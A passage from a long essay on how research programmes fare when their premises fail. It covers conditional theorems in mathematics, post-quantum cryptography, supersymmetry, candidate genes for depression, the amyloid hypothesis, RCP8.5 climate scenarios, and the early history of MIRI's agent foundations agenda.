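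Heilbronn's half of the argument depends on where the misplaced zero is. Nobody knew, so nobody could calculate how large *d* must be before class numbers always exceed 1. Nine systems with class number 1 were known, and Heilbronn and Edward Linfoot could show only that there was at most one more. Mathematicians did not agree until the 1960s that there is no tenth.

If the generalised Riemann hypothesis were proved, mathematicians would no longer need Heilbronn's half of the proof, which assumes the hypothesis is false. Under the hypothesis, class numbers grow almost as fast as √*d*, with calculable constants. Without it, the best calculable lower bound grows only about as fast as the natural logarithm of *d*. For a 20-digit *d*, √*d* is several billion, and the logarithm is about 45.

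### A chain from waves to needles

Other conditional theorems link one conjecture to another. In 1991 Christopher Sogge proposed the *local smoothing conjecture*, which limits how high waves can be on average over a stretch of time. A ring-shaped ripple that travels inwards may focus into a very high peak at the centre, but only for an instant.

During the 1990s, analysts showed that this conjecture implies two others through a third, the Bochner–Riesz conjecture. Elias Stein's *restriction conjecture* limits how strongly waves can pile up when their frequencies lie on a curved surface such as a sphere. The *Kakeya conjecture* is that a set containing a line segment of length 1 in every direction must have the full dimension of the space around it, even if the set has zero volume.

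The restriction conjecture implies the Kakeya conjecture because analysts can build waves that travel along thin tubes, one for each needle. If the set containing the needles had too low a dimension, the tubes would overlap so much that the combined waves would exceed Stein's limit.

On 26 October 2026 OpenAI announced that its models had proved local smoothing in every dimension (观点新媒体, *OpenAI宣布三项科学新成果 数学与计算机成果通过Lean验证*, 2026). The restriction and Kakeya conjectures followed at once, without separate proofs, because analysts had shown about thirty years earlier that local smoothing implies both.

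The implications in the chain run in only one direction, from local smoothing to restriction to Kakeya. Hong Wang and Joshua Zahl's 2025 proof of the Kakeya conjecture in three dimensions therefore did not prove restriction or local smoothing, although it was evidence for both. Suppose a mathematician had given local smoothing a probability of 0.6 and Kakeya, which it implies, a probability of 0.8. Learning that Kakeya is true should raise the probability of local smoothing to 0.6 / 0.8 = 0.75. A counterexample to Kakeya would have refuted every conjecture in the chain.

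### The Unique Games Conjecture

A more contested premise in theoretical computer science is the *Unique Games Conjecture*, which Subhash Khot proposed in 2002. It concerns puzzles in which a solver colours the districts of a map. Each rule links two districts, so that the colour of one determines the colour of the other. If some colouring satisfies every rule, it is easy to find, because the solver can try each colour for one district and follow the rules from there. Khot conjectured that the problem becomes very hard if a few rules must fail. Under his conjecture, with enough colours, even distinguishing puzzles in which 99% of the rules can be satisfied from those in which at most 1% can is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as a large class of problems that nobody knows how to solve efficiently.

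Khot and others then showed that many familiar methods could not be improved if his conjecture was true. One such method, from the 1990s, is for Max-Cut, the problem of dividing a network into two groups so that as many links as possible run between them. It always gets at least 87.8% of the best possible number of links. If the conjecture is true, guaranteeing any higher percentage is NP-hard.

In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) writes that his wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, had spent her career working towards a proof of the conjecture and never doubted it, though many of her colleagues did. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released a proof found by an unreleased model, along with a Lean certificate. Moshkovitz had trouble reading the proof and thought it looked like the work of "someone who's on psychedelics". Aaronson added that apparently no human had yet understood it.

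The dispute did not stop researchers from using the conjecture. A doubter could take the Max-Cut theorem to mean that a better method would refute Khot's conjecture, and could try to find one. Because the theorem stated the conjecture as a premise, researchers could rely on it without first persuading everyone else that it was true.

OpenAI's release also contained proofs that do not rely on the conjecture. According to the *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), these proofs establish the limits for Max-Cut and several other problems directly from older theorems. Those limits would still have been correct if the conjecture had been false.

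These theorems still depend on P ≠ NP, an open conjecture, because NP-hard problems are impossible to solve efficiently only if it is true. Researchers once needed a second conjecture as well to rule out a better Max-Cut method, but now they need only P ≠ NP.

### A premise that proved false

The Exponential Time Hypothesis had the opposite outcome. It concerns 3-SAT, a puzzle in which the solver must set switches to satisfy every rule in a list. Each rule names three switches and a position for each, and at least one of the three must be in its named position. Ten switches have about 1,000 combinations, and each extra switch doubles the number. The best methods did better than trying every combination, but still multiplied the work by about 1.3 for each extra switch. In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi conjectured that no method can push this factor arbitrarily close to 1.

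In October 2026, models from OpenAI and Anthropic each refuted the hypothesis. *OpenAI用AI反驳了支撑计算机科学近30年的基础性假设* (许, 2026) reports that the computer scientist Ryan Williams is leading the effort to understand OpenAI's proof and has recruited Impagliazzo and Paturi to help. Impagliazzo called the first version completely unreadable. The group plans to write a readable version and hold an in-person review meeting in 2027.

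Researchers had used the hypothesis to argue that many other problems must be slow to solve. For example, it implied a minimum time for finding a group of *k* people in a social network who all know each other. As is usual for such results, the theorem was that a fast enough method for finding these groups would give a fast method for 3-SAT. The theorem is still true, but since a fast method for 3-SAT now exists, it is no longer evidence that finding the groups is slow.

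It gives no fast method for finding them either, so the time they require is an open question again. People can also translate some problems, such as colouring a map with three colours, into 3-SAT, and the new 3-SAT method does help with those. Researchers need to check each theorem separately, and they can use the stated premise to identify which ones to examine.

Little has changed in practice so far. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated that even the better version of OpenAI's method avoids trying every combination only for puzzles with at least 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables or clauses. That number has more than 39,000 digits, while the number of atoms in the observable universe has about 80 digits. Voss (2026), in *AI Models Independently Refute 27-Year-Old ETH Conjecture*, reports that Anthropic's method beats brute force only with more than 10¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ variables. The hypothesis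 was false as a statement about all sizes, but these methods would not have caused any mistakes for an engineer who relied on it for puzzles that fit in a computer.

### When people rely on the premise for security

Cryptographers also state their premises. A typical security proof shows that anyone who can break a scheme can also solve some mathematical problem, so the scheme is safe if the problem is hard. But a bank or government that adopts the scheme relies on that premise, and its secrets can be exposed if the premise is false.

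HAWK was a digital signature scheme, which let a recipient check who sent a message and whether anyone had altered it. Its designers relied on the difficulty of finding the rotation that turns one many-dimensional grid of points into another. HAWK was a candidate for a US standard and had survived two years of expert review. In July 2026 Anthropic announced in *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* that its model Claude Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, had found an attack that effectively halved HAWK's key strength. The model took 60 hours and cost about $100,000 to run. The designers withdrew HAWK the next day, according to PostQuantum.com's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude* (2026).

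Halving the strength cuts the attacker's work by far more than half, because cryptographers count strength in bits and each bit doubles the work. Breaking a key with 128 bits of strength takes about 2¹²⁸ steps. With 64 bits it takes about 2⁶⁴, 18 billion billion times fewer.

Nobody had deployed HAWK, so the only loss was the work of designing and reviewing it. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which runs the selection, publishes candidates and invites everyone to attack them for years before it approves any, so re-examining the premise is part of the process. This had worked before, in 2022, when Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru broke another candidate, SIKE, in about an hour on a single processor core.

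These cases also show how little a clean record can prove. HAWK's two years without a serious attack were some evidence that it was secure, but the strength of that evidence depended on which attacks people had tried. Now that a model can search for new attacks at $100,000 per search, another year without a serious attack would be stronger evidence, provided somebody pays for the searches.

### Preparing for a machine nobody has built

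HAWK belonged to *post-quantum cryptography*, which aims to resist quantum computers. Much of today's encryption relies on the difficulty of factoring large numbers. In 1994 Peter Shor showed that a large enough quantum computer could factor them quickly. Experts have disagreed ever since about whether and when anyone will build such a computer. NIST nevertheless asked for replacement schemes in 2016 and published its first three standards in August 2024.

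Waiting for agreement would have been risky, because an attacker can record encrypted messages now and decrypt them when the machine exists. The mathematician Michele Mosca put the problem in a simple inequality. Let *x* be the number of years for which messages must stay secret, *y* the number of years it will take to switch to new encryption and *z* the number of years until a quantum computer can break the old kind. There is a problem if

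*x* + *y* > *z*.

A message sent in year *y*, just before the switch is complete, must stay secret until year *x* + *y*. If the machine arrives before then, the attacker can read it.

Suppose a hospital must keep records secret for 10 years and needs 7 years to switch, so *x* + *y* is 17. If the machine arrives in 12 years, any record sent after year 2 will still be sensitive when attackers can read it. The hospital will keep sending such records until year 7, exposing five years' worth (17 − 12). If the machine takes 20 years, the hospital can start switching up to three years late without exposing any sensitive records.

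If the records had to stay secret for 30 years, *x* alone would be greater than 12. Even an immediate switch could only stop the number of exposed records from growing, because it could not protect those that attackers had already copied.

The hospital can decide without experts agreeing on the date. If one expects the machine in 8 years and another in 15, both forecasts are below 17 and lead to the same decision. Like Mara's weak debate, an argument between them would not help with the decision. The machine doesn't have to be likely, either. If exposing the records would cost 50 times as much as starting the switch now, and starting now would prevent the whole loss, the hospital should start if it thinks the machine has more than a 2% chance of arriving in time to do the damage.

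Estimates of *z* can fall without anyone building better hardware. In 2019 Craig Gidney and Martin Ekerå estimated that factoring a 2048-bit number, a common size for encryption keys, would take eight hours on a machine with 20 million imperfect qubits (the basic units of a quantum computer). In May 2025 Gidney lowered the estimate to fewer than a million qubits, with a longer running time of less than a week, under the same hardware assumptions. The largest machines then had only about a thousand qubits, so the new estimate did not mean that attacks were close. But anyone who had predicted a date from the 20 million figure and the growth rate of machines needed to revise it.

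In a November 2024 draft plan, NIST proposed to disallow the vulnerable schemes after 2035. If the hospital switched at that deadline, its last vulnerable records would need protection until 2045. The schedule would therefore be safe for the hospital only if no machine able to break those schemes existed before 2045.

Switching early is also risky, because a new scheme may have a weakness like HAWK's. Engineers can reduce this risk by using an old and a new scheme together, so that an attacker has to break both. Google's Chrome browser has done this for many connections since 2024. Suppose that, while the records are sensitive, the old scheme has a 30% chance of being broken and the new one a 5% chance. If the two are independent, the chance that both fail is 1.5%. The hospital can then prepare for quantum computers without relying entirely on the new mathematics being sound.

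## How did empirical sciences fare when their premises shifted?

When Alpöge's proof appeared, number theorists could find the affected theorems by checking which hypothesis each one assumed. Empirical scientists rarely state their premises so explicitly. A drug company may spend a billion dollars based on a theory about what causes a disease, and an engineer may plan a sea wall around a guess about future coal use. If the theory or guess is wrong, someone has to work out which results still hold. Physicists, geneticists, Alzheimer's researchers and climate scientists have all had to do this, and some kept much more of their work than others.

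### Supersymmetry and naturalness

*Supersymmetry* is the theory that every known kind of particle has an undetected partner. Many physicists expected the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), which began its research programme in 2010, to produce some of these partners. Their main reason was *naturalness*, the assumption that the constants of physics do not depend on extraordinary coincidences.

The coincidence they had in mind concerns the mass of the Higgs boson, which is 125 GeV, or about 133 times that of a proton. In quantum theory, the square of this mass is a starting value plus corrections from every particle that interacts with the Higgs. The corrections grow with the square of the highest energy at which the theory holds. If it holds up to the energies at which gravity becomes strong, around 10¹⁹ GeV, the corrections are more than 10³⁰ times larger than the squared mass, and the starting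 value has to cancel them to about thirty digits.

Supersymmetry removes the coincidence because each partner's correction has the opposite sign from its matching particle's. If their masses were equal, the two corrections would cancel exactly. A heavier partner leaves a remainder that grows roughly with the square of its mass, so a 2 TeV (2,000 GeV) *top squark*, the top quark's partner, leaves about four times as much as a 1 TeV one. To keep the remainder small, partners that strongly affect the Higgs should be fairly light. *Searches for strong production of supersymmetric particles with the ATLAS detector* (Greco, 2026) still gives this as a reason to expect some of them within the LHC's reach.

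Physicists disagree about how strong the argument is. Calling a cancellation unlikely requires some idea of how likely the other possible values were, but physicists have only one universe to observe and no agreed probabilities for its constants.

Experiments have found none of the partner particles that supersymmetry predicts. *Prospects for supersymmetry at high luminosity LHC* (2025) reports that top squarks must weigh at least 1.2–1.3 TeV, about ten times as much as the Higgs. But this limit depends on the mass of the *neutralino*, a lighter partner that escapes the detector unseen. A top squark would decay into ordinary particles and a neutralino, and if the neutralino is almost as heavy as the top squark, little energy is left for anything the detector can see. *Impact of quark flavor violating SUSY on h(125) decays* (2025) therefore lists a top-squark limit of about 1.26 TeV for neutralinos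 lighter than 0.62 TeV, and no limit for heavier ones.

The share of supersymmetry that the LHC has ruled out depends on which masses are assumed to have been possible. *pMSSM versus complete models and the excellent prospects for top-squark discovery at HL-LHC* (2026) scans a very wide range of masses in a version of the theory with 19 adjustable parameters. A reader of that scan might conclude that the LHC has excluded only a tiny part of the possibilities and that supersymmetry is almost never natural. *Supersymmetry searches in CMS Run 2* (2025) starts from several sets of prior assumptions, one of which requires naturalness, and finds that the masses still possible have shifted upwards under all of them.

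Many theorists kept supersymmetry but changed what counted as natural. Earlier measures of naturalness required top squarks much lighter than LHC results now allow. *Prospects for supersymmetry* puts the natural limit for top squarks at 2–3 TeV and allows the partners of the lighter quarks to weigh up to 30–40 TeV, far too heavy for the LHC to produce.

A newer measure, Δ_EW, starts from an equation in which several terms add up to half the square of the Z boson's mass, *m*_Z, which is 91 GeV:

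Δ_EW = (largest term) / (*m*_Z² / 2).

A value of 100 means that the other terms must cancel about 99% of the largest one. One of the terms is μ², where μ is roughly the mass of the Higgs boson's partners. Those partners can weigh up to about 645 GeV if theorists accept values up to 100, and up to about 910 GeV if they accept values up to 200. *pMSSM versus complete models* calls versions of the theory with values below 100 "semi-natural", while the CMS review uses 200 as its cut-off. The theory gives no reason to prefer either cut-off.

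Advocates of the newer measure argue that older ones exaggerated the coincidence by treating related quantities as independent. They may be right, and the change still leaves physicists something to look for, as Lakatos required. They plan to search for heavier top squarks with an upgraded LHC around 2030. If they find none and theorists then move the natural limit to 5 TeV, the programme will look much more degenerating.

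Other theorists gave up naturalness. In 2004, before the LHC had started, Nima Arkani-Hamed and Savas Dimopoulos accepted the coincidence and proposed a version of supersymmetry in which most of the partners could be very heavy. In 2017 Gian Giudice, who led theoretical physics at CERN, the laboratory that runs the LHC, wrote an essay called *The Dawn of the Post-Naturalness Era*.

In supersymmetry research, experimenters lost less than theorists, because a search that finds no excess of collisions with missing energy limits any theory that predicts one, whether or not it involves supersymmetry. A theorist's ten years of calculations about how a 400 GeV top squark would decay have fewer uses.

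### Candidate genes for depression

In depression research, the premise failed more completely. Twin studies had shown that depression is partly heritable, but geneticists in the 1990s could examine only a few genes at a time. They chose *candidate genes*, which seemed likely to matter because of what they do in the brain. One such gene carries the instructions for a protein that clears away serotonin, a chemical messenger. Common antidepressants block this protein. A stretch of DNA next to the gene, called *5-HTTLPR*, comes in a short and a long version.

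In 1996 Klaus-Peter Lesch and colleagues linked the short version of 5-HTTLPR to anxiety. In 2003 Avshalom Caspi and colleagues reported, from a study of 847 New Zealanders, that people with the short version were more likely to become depressed after stressful events. Hundreds of papers on 5-HTTLPR followed. *The Genetics of Major Depression*, a review written in 2013, found more than 1,500 articles in a search for genetic associations with depression. Researchers had tested almost 200 genes, but few groups agreed.

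The premise was that a single common variant, chosen for its biology, would have an effect large enough to detect in a few hundred people. In 2019 Richard Border and colleagues tested it on samples of 62,138 to 443,264 people. Their preregistered analyses covered the 18 most studied candidate genes, including the one next to 5-HTTLPR. They tried several definitions of depression and several kinds of adversity, such as childhood abuse and poverty. They found no clear evidence that any of these variants was associated with depression, alone or in combination with adversity. As a group, the candidate genes were no more associated with depression than other genes.

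The fault had gone unnoticed in the earlier papers partly because their samples were small. *The Genetics of Major Depression* lists a meta-analysis of 39 studies of 5-HTTLPR with 6,836 patients and 14,903 healthy people, or about 175 patients and 382 healthy people per study. The meta-analysis found that the variant raised the odds of depression by 9%. Even if that figure were right, a study of average size would have had only about a 10% chance of a statistically significant result, compared with 5% if the variant did nothing. A positive result was therefore only weak evidence that the variant had an effect.

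It was also bound to exaggerate effects. In a study of that size, an increase in the odds has to be at least 29% to count as significant, three times the figure in the meta-analysis. A journal that published only significant studies would therefore report large effects even if the true one was tiny or zero. Researchers who used those published figures to plan their own studies would again recruit too few people.

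They also had many chances to find a significant result by luck. Suppose a team has four measures of depression and five of stress, and tests the variant with each pair. If there is no real effect and the 20 tests are independent, the chance that at least one is significant is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. *Gene–Physical Activity Interplay in Depression* describes this pattern in studies of how genes interact with people's circumstances, which tended to report large effects from modest samples with flexible analysis.

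Such interactions helped researchers keep the premise despite null results. A team that found no link between 5-HTTLPR and depression could propose that the variant mattered only under stress, and a team that found no effect of stress could propose that it mattered only in women or only after childhood trauma. Each proposal led to a new study that assumed the variant was important.

Warnings came well before 2019. In 2009, Neil Risch and colleagues pooled 14 studies with 14,250 participants and found no sign of the effect Caspi had reported. *Gene–Environment Interaction in Major Depression*, from 2015, cites a meta-analysis that found little support for candidate genes in general. Research on candidate genes continued after Border's result. *Association study of six candidate genes with major depressive disorder*, published in 2021, found no association in patients from Pakistan but still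 recommended studying the same six genes in more detail.

Most geneticists had meanwhile moved to genome-wide studies, which scan the whole genome rather than genes chosen in advance. According to *Gene–Physical Activity Interplay in Depression*, these studies have linked dozens to hundreds of places in the genome to depression, each with a very small effect. *Investigating the role of the relaxin-3/RXFP3 system in neuropsychiatric disorders*, a candidate-gene study that found nothing, cites Border's result as another reason for the shift.

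The candidate-gene papers were of little further use. Teams could reuse stored DNA and medical records, and null results remained correct. But a positive finding about when 5-HTTLPR causes depression is almost useless if 5-HTTLPR doesn't cause depression.

### Amyloid and Alzheimer's disease

The brains of people with Alzheimer's disease contain plaques of beta-amyloid, the protein in the muscle papers that Greenberg studied. In 1992 John Hardy and Gerald Higgins set out the *amyloid cascade hypothesis*. They argued that a build-up of this protein starts the disease and leads to tangles of another protein, tau, then to the death of nerve cells and finally to dementia. The evidence for this hypothesis was much stronger than it ever was for 5-HTTLPR. Some families carry rare mutations that affect how the body makes beta-amyloid, and people who inherit them almost always develop Alzheimer's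 early.

Drug companies added a second premise, that removing amyloid would help people who already had symptoms. This does not follow from the first, since amyloid could start the disease without being needed to sustain it. According to Quanta Magazine's *What Causes Alzheimer's?* (2022), companies had by then spent billions of dollars testing dozens of drugs that targeted plaques, and almost none of the trials had shown a meaningful benefit.

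Critics say that believers in the theory deprived its rivals of funding. In 2019 the journalist Sharon Begley, writing for the medical news site STAT, interviewed more than two dozen scientists with other ideas. She concluded, in a passage quoted by The Free Press, that the most influential researchers had "systematically thwarted alternative approaches" through their hold on journals, grants and jobs. In a first-person account for the Good Science Project, a scientist who thought the disease came from nerve cells trying to divide describes years of trouble getting grants and publishing in top journals.

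These accounts deserve some weight because so many are similar, but they come from people who lost the competition for funds, and interviews cannot show how good the rejected proposals were. A funder might have preferred amyloid simply because the genetic evidence for it was better. Kitcher's argument for dividing a field suggests that this preference could still have been a mistake, because researchers would probably learn less from a twenty-first trial of one idea than from the first serious test of a rival.

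Two drugs, lecanemab and donanemab, eventually did better. Both are antibodies that attach to amyloid so that the body can clear it. Their trials scored dementia from 0 to 18, with higher scores being worse. *Amyloid-beta-targeting monoclonal antibodies in early Alzheimer’s disease* (Santos and da Silva, 2026) compares the results.

| | Lecanemab | Donanemab |
|---|---|---|
| Length of trial | 18 months | 76 weeks |
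| Points less decline than on placebo | 0.45 | 0.67 |
| Patients with brain swelling or fluid on scans | 12.6% | 24.0% |

The 0.67 is for patients with low or medium levels of tau. By the usual estimates, a difference matters to patients if it is at least about 1 point in mild cognitive impairment, the stage before dementia, or 2 points in mild dementia. Both drugs fall short. But researchers derived those thresholds from drugs that relieve symptoms, so the thresholds may undervalue a drug that slows the disease. In the lecanemab trial, patients on placebo worsened by 1.66 points and treated patients by 1.21. If decline was steady, treated patients worsened as much in 18 months as patients on placebo did in about 13.

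The newest dispute is over what such results imply about the theory. In April 2026, a Cochrane systematic review combined 17 trials of seven antibodies, with 20,342 participants in total. It called the effect on cognition and dementia severity "trivial" and concluded that removing amyloid does not seem to bring clinically meaningful benefits.

Four of the seven amyloid antibodies removed no plaque or removed it incompletely, so an average over all seven cannot show what happens when a drug removes it. Tijms, van Harten and colleagues (2026), in *Analytical framing of Amyloid beta monoclonal antibody trials in Alzheimer's disease*, compare this averaging to testing a vacuum cleaner, a sponge, a mop and an industrial degreaser on different kinds of dirt and concluding that cleaning doesn't work. *Beyond the Cochrane review* calls the problem a "dilution effect" and considers the benefits of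 the approved drugs meaningful. Santos and da Silva are less enthusiastic about the drugs but agree with this criticism of the average.

The Cochrane reviewers answered in a *Letter to the editor* that some of the older antibodies, including gantenerumab, removed amyloid, and that they had also analysed each drug separately. Doctors measure amyloid on a scale where 0 is typical of a healthy young brain and 100 of mild Alzheimer's dementia. Gantenerumab lowered it by 56 to 66 points relative to placebo, about as much as lecanemab's 59, so the reviewers have a point about that drug. Defenders of the theory reply that only about a quarter of gantenerumab patients fell below the level at which doctors consider a brain clear of plaque. That may be the right explanation, but it is an adjustment to the theory's protective belt and needs its own test.

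A better test is whether patients decline more slowly when a drug removes more amyloid. Santos and da Silva describe an analysis of the lecanemab, donanemab and gantenerumab trials that estimated a benefit of about 0.06 points on the dementia scale for every 10 points of amyloid removed. By that estimate, even donanemab's reduction of 88 points would produce a benefit of only about half a point over the length of a trial. The analysis assumes that the drugs affect patients only by removing amyloid.

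The theory is therefore partly upheld, since amyloid seems to contribute to the disease, but removing it after symptoms begin helps only a little. Its defenders now want to treat people earlier, and two large trials in people without symptoms had no reported results as of September 2026. Follow-up of the existing trials gives earlier treatment some support. After three years, patients who had started lecanemab early were still doing better than those who had started late. But the companies did these analyses themselves, and treated patients did not decline any more slowly as time went on.

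Much of the research would have been useful even if both drugs had failed. Scans that measure amyloid in living patients help doctors diagnose Alzheimer's, and researchers with other theories can use them to choose participants for their own trials.

### How a worst case became "business as usual"

Climate scientists began with a premise that had been labelled as high. To simulate the future climate, they need to assume how much greenhouse gas people will emit, and around 2010 energy researchers gave them four pathways. The highest, *RCP8.5*, leads to an extra 8.5 watts of trapped heat per square metre by 2100. Riahi, Rao and colleagues (2011) introduced it as the upper bound of the four and as high compared with other published scenarios. Hausfather (2019), in *The high-emissions ‘RCP8.5’ global warming scenario*, explains that its emissions were higher than in about 90% of the scenarios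 that assumed no climate policy. Under RCP8.5, people would burn 6.5 times as much coal in 2100 as they did when Hausfather was writing.

RCP8.5 was also the only one of the four scenarios that contained no climate policy, so researchers comparing worlds with and without policy had no alternative until a fuller set of scenarios arrived in 2017, about five years late. Riahi and colleagues had called RCP8.5 "a high-emission business as usual scenario", meaning one at the high end of such scenarios. Hundreds of later papers dropped "high-emission" and called it simply "business as usual". Riahi told Hausfather he wished he had been clearer.

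In 2017, Justin Ritchie and Hadi Dowlatabadi questioned whether the world had enough recoverable coal for RCP8.5, the worst-case emissions scenario. In January 2020, Zeke Hausfather and Glen Peters argued in *Nature* that people should no longer present the worst case as the most likely future. They wrote that cheaper clean energy and a plateau in coal use were making it less plausible every year.

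Christopher Schwalm, Spencer Glendon and Philip Duffy defended the scenario later that year. They found that RCP8.5 was within 1% of the world's total emissions since 2005, and argued that it was also the best match up to 2050 under current policies, according to Woodwell Climate Research Center's *“Worst case” CO2 emissions scenario is best match for assessing climate risk*. It was reasonable to check this period because many decisions depend on the next thirty years rather than on 2100. But the four pathways differ far less in their first fifteen years than in their last fifty, so a close match in 2020 is weak evidence about coal use in 2090.

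Estimates of how likely such high emissions are have varied widely. Hausfather cites a study co-authored by the economist William Nordhaus that gave a 35% chance of exceeding RCP8.5 by the end of the century, and a survey in which energy experts gave RCP8.5 a 5% chance assuming no climate policy. *High radiative forcing climate scenario relevance analyzed with a ten-million-member ensemble* puts the chance of exceeding RCP8.5's successor, SSP5-8.5, in 2100 well below 1%. The experts' assumption of no climate policy explains part of the gap.

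The label remained in use after it was criticized. *Analyzing climate change impacts on health, energy, water resources, and biodiversity sectors* (2021), for example, describes RCP8.5 as what will happen if current emissions continue. Pielke (2024), in *The Unstoppable Momentum of Outdated Science*, counted almost 17,000 studies that used the scenario in 2020 and more than 45,000 by 2024. Pielke is a persistent critic of how climate scientists use scenarios, and the count includes papers that used RCP8.5 properly, as an extreme case.

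Researchers have good reasons to study an extreme case. The effects of large warming are easier to tell from natural variation in the weather. Lower human emissions could also lead to very high warming if thawing permafrost released enough gas. Results from RCP8.5 are often easy to restate by level of warming instead of by date. A team that simulated it can report what happens to rainfall when the world is 3°C warmer, without claiming that this will happen by 2070. This works less well for ice sheets and sea level, which respond slowly and depend on how long the warmth has lasted.

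Gavin Schmidt, a climate scientist, therefore thought the dispute mattered little. At RealClimate (2020), he proposed rating such criticisms by how many edits they required, from rewriting every paper to changing "a sentence or two". He was happy to stop saying "business as usual", but did not find the change very substantive. His view is fair for a paper on how clouds respond to heat. But if a paper estimates what climate change will cost if governments do nothing more, replacing RCP8.5 with a more likely scenario changes the main result.

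The newest scenarios, which will inform the next report of the UN's climate panel, leave out the high-emissions scenarios RCP8.5 and SSP5-8.5. *The Scenario Model Intercomparison Project for CMIP7 (ScenarioMIP-CMIP7)* (Van Vuuren, O'Neill and colleagues, 2026) calls emissions that high "implausible", citing the cost of renewables, climate policy and recent trends. *The CMIP7 emissions scenarios* (Hausfather, 2026) compares the old and new sets.

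| Scenario | CO₂ emissions, 2024–2100 (billion tonnes) | Warming by 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| SSP5-8.5 (old highest) | about 7,600 | 4.7°C |
| High (new highest) | 3,820 | 3.3°C |
| Medium (policies as of 2025) | 2,814 | 2.9°C |

The new set has no scenarios without climate policy, so nobody can mistake one for business as usual. Van Vuuren and colleagues also state conditions that earlier readers often missed. They give no probabilities, and they judge their scenarios plausible only assuming that climate change itself does not disrupt the economy. This assumption matters most for the hottest scenarios.

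People still disagree about what the change means. In May 2026 US President Donald Trump posted that the UN's top climate committee had admitted its projections were wrong. Hausfather, Peters and Forster (2026) reply in *On the death of RCP8.5* that RCP8.5 was never a forecast. They estimate that policy and technology have cut expected warming in 2100 by about 0.7°C. The other 1°C of the gap between RCP8.5 and the medium scenario existed from the start, because RCP8.5 was never the likely outcome. Papers that called RCP8.5 business as usual wrongly treated it as the likely outcome, and so does anyone who credits climate policy with the whole 1.7°C.

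### What decided how much survived

| Premise | What moved it | How long it took | What stayed useful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supersymmetric partners are light enough for the LHC | Collider searches | Physicists still disagree after 16 years | Limits on any new particle that behaves in a similar way |
| Single genes have detectable effects on depression | Samples of up to 443,264 people | 23 years from Lesch's paper to Border's | Stored samples and null results |
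| Removing amyloid helps patients with symptoms | Placebo-controlled trials | 31 years from the theory to the published lecanemab trial | Brain scans and two modestly effective drugs |
| RCP8.5 is business as usual | Trends in coal and renewables | 9 years from the 2017 critique to the new scenarios | Most simulations, with a new label |

Climate scientists could correct their work most easily because their premise had a name. Anyone can search a paper for "RCP8.5" and see which of its numbers depend on that scenario. Geneticists rarely wrote "we assume that this variant has a large effect". They built the assumption into their studies by recruiting only 200 patients, so editing the text afterwards could not correct it.

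Some labels also covered two separate claims. People used "supersymmetry" both for the theory and for the prediction that the LHC would confirm it, and "the amyloid hypothesis" both for the claim that amyloid is a cause of Alzheimer's and for the claim that targeting it would treat the disease. In each case the evidence counted mainly against the second claim. Critics then announced that the theory had failed, while defenders correctly pointed out that the first claim had not been refuted.

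The plausibility of a premise did not determine how much of the research built on it remained useful. RCP8.5 was always an unlikely future, but most of the simulations based on it remain useful because they show how the atmosphere responds to a given amount of greenhouse gas, whether or not anyone emits that much. Lesch and Caspi started from a reasonable idea, but most of the positive results that followed were probably noise. Mara's test results for her monitor are more like the climate simulations, because they do not depend on when AGI arrives.

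All four fields eventually got evidence from outside the programme, which people could collect in the same way whether or not the premise was true. The LHC records collisions regardless of what theorists expect. A genome-wide study does not start from a candidate gene, and coal statistics come from people with no interest in climate models. Amyloid researchers could have kept reporting that their drugs cleared plaque, but the trials also measured patients' memory and ability to look after themselves.

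Such evidence did not always bring a quick response. Climate scientists could watch coal use level off year by year, but modelling groups change their shared scenarios only every six or seven years. The LHC's results came quickly, but theorists still disagree about them, partly because they had never agreed on the mass at which they would give up naturalness.

These cases cannot show how often contested premises fail. People write about such cases because they were expensive or embarrassing, whereas a premise that a field drops after two years leaves little to write about. People also overlook successful premises, because once everyone accepts them they become ordinary textbook facts.

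Continental drift is a contested premise that succeeded. Alfred Wegener proposed in 1912 that the continents had once been joined, and most geologists rejected the idea, partly because he had no convincing account of what could move them. A few built on it anyway. In 1923 the South African geologist Alexander du Toit went to South America to compare its rocks with those at home, and found that they matched in detail. His comparisons would have been accurate even if Wegener had been wrong. In 1940, drift could still easily have been counted as a failed premise. In the 1960s, surveys of the sea floor found magnetic stripes in matching patterns on either side of underwater ridges, as expected if new floor forms there and spreads apart, and within a few years most geologists accepted that continents move.

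## How did alignment agendas fare when their premises shifted?

Alignment researchers have had to revise some of their premises within ten years, because the technology they study kept changing. Geologists, by comparison, took about fifty years to accept that Wegener was right about continental drift. None of the alignment cases is settled, since nobody has built AGI, but several groups have published which premises they dropped, when and why.

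### MIRI's theory of agents

Yudkowsky and two others founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2000 to bring about smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible, assuming that greater intelligence would bring greater morality. When he looked into that assumption, he decided it was completely wrong, and by about 2003 the institute had turned to alignment.

MIRI's best-known programme, *agent foundations*, started in 2013 and looks for the mathematics of how an ideal reasoner should think and choose. Its founding paper, by Soares and Fallenstein, came out on 23 December 2014, the same day as MIRI's *Our new technical research agenda overview*. The paper, later retitled *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, sorts the open problems into designing highly reliable agents, making agents tolerant of errors, and specifying what they should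 value.

MIRI's researchers chose theory because nobody knew what smarter-than-human AI would look like. In its summary of the agenda, MIRI reasoned that basic concepts were most likely to be useful whatever engineers ended up building. Soares (2015), in *MIRI’s New Technical Research Agenda*, describes problems that "must be solved" before anyone can build such systems to be reliably aligned. The plan makes sense only if people can solve these problems before AGI arrives. This didn't look reckless in 2014, because the researchers thought AGI might be decades away.

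One of the problems was *logical uncertainty*. Standard probability theory describes a reasoner who already knows every logical consequence of what it knows, which no real reasoner does. Someone who hasn't computed the trillionth decimal digit of π can sensibly give a probability of one in ten that it is 7, even though the definition of π determines the answer. In September 2016 Scott Garrabrant and four colleagues published a theory of such probabilities, called *logical induction*. It treats them as prices in a market where programs bet on mathematical statements, and sets the prices so that no efficient program can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited loss. The algorithm for setting the prices is far too slow to use, but its existence proves that prices can be set this way.

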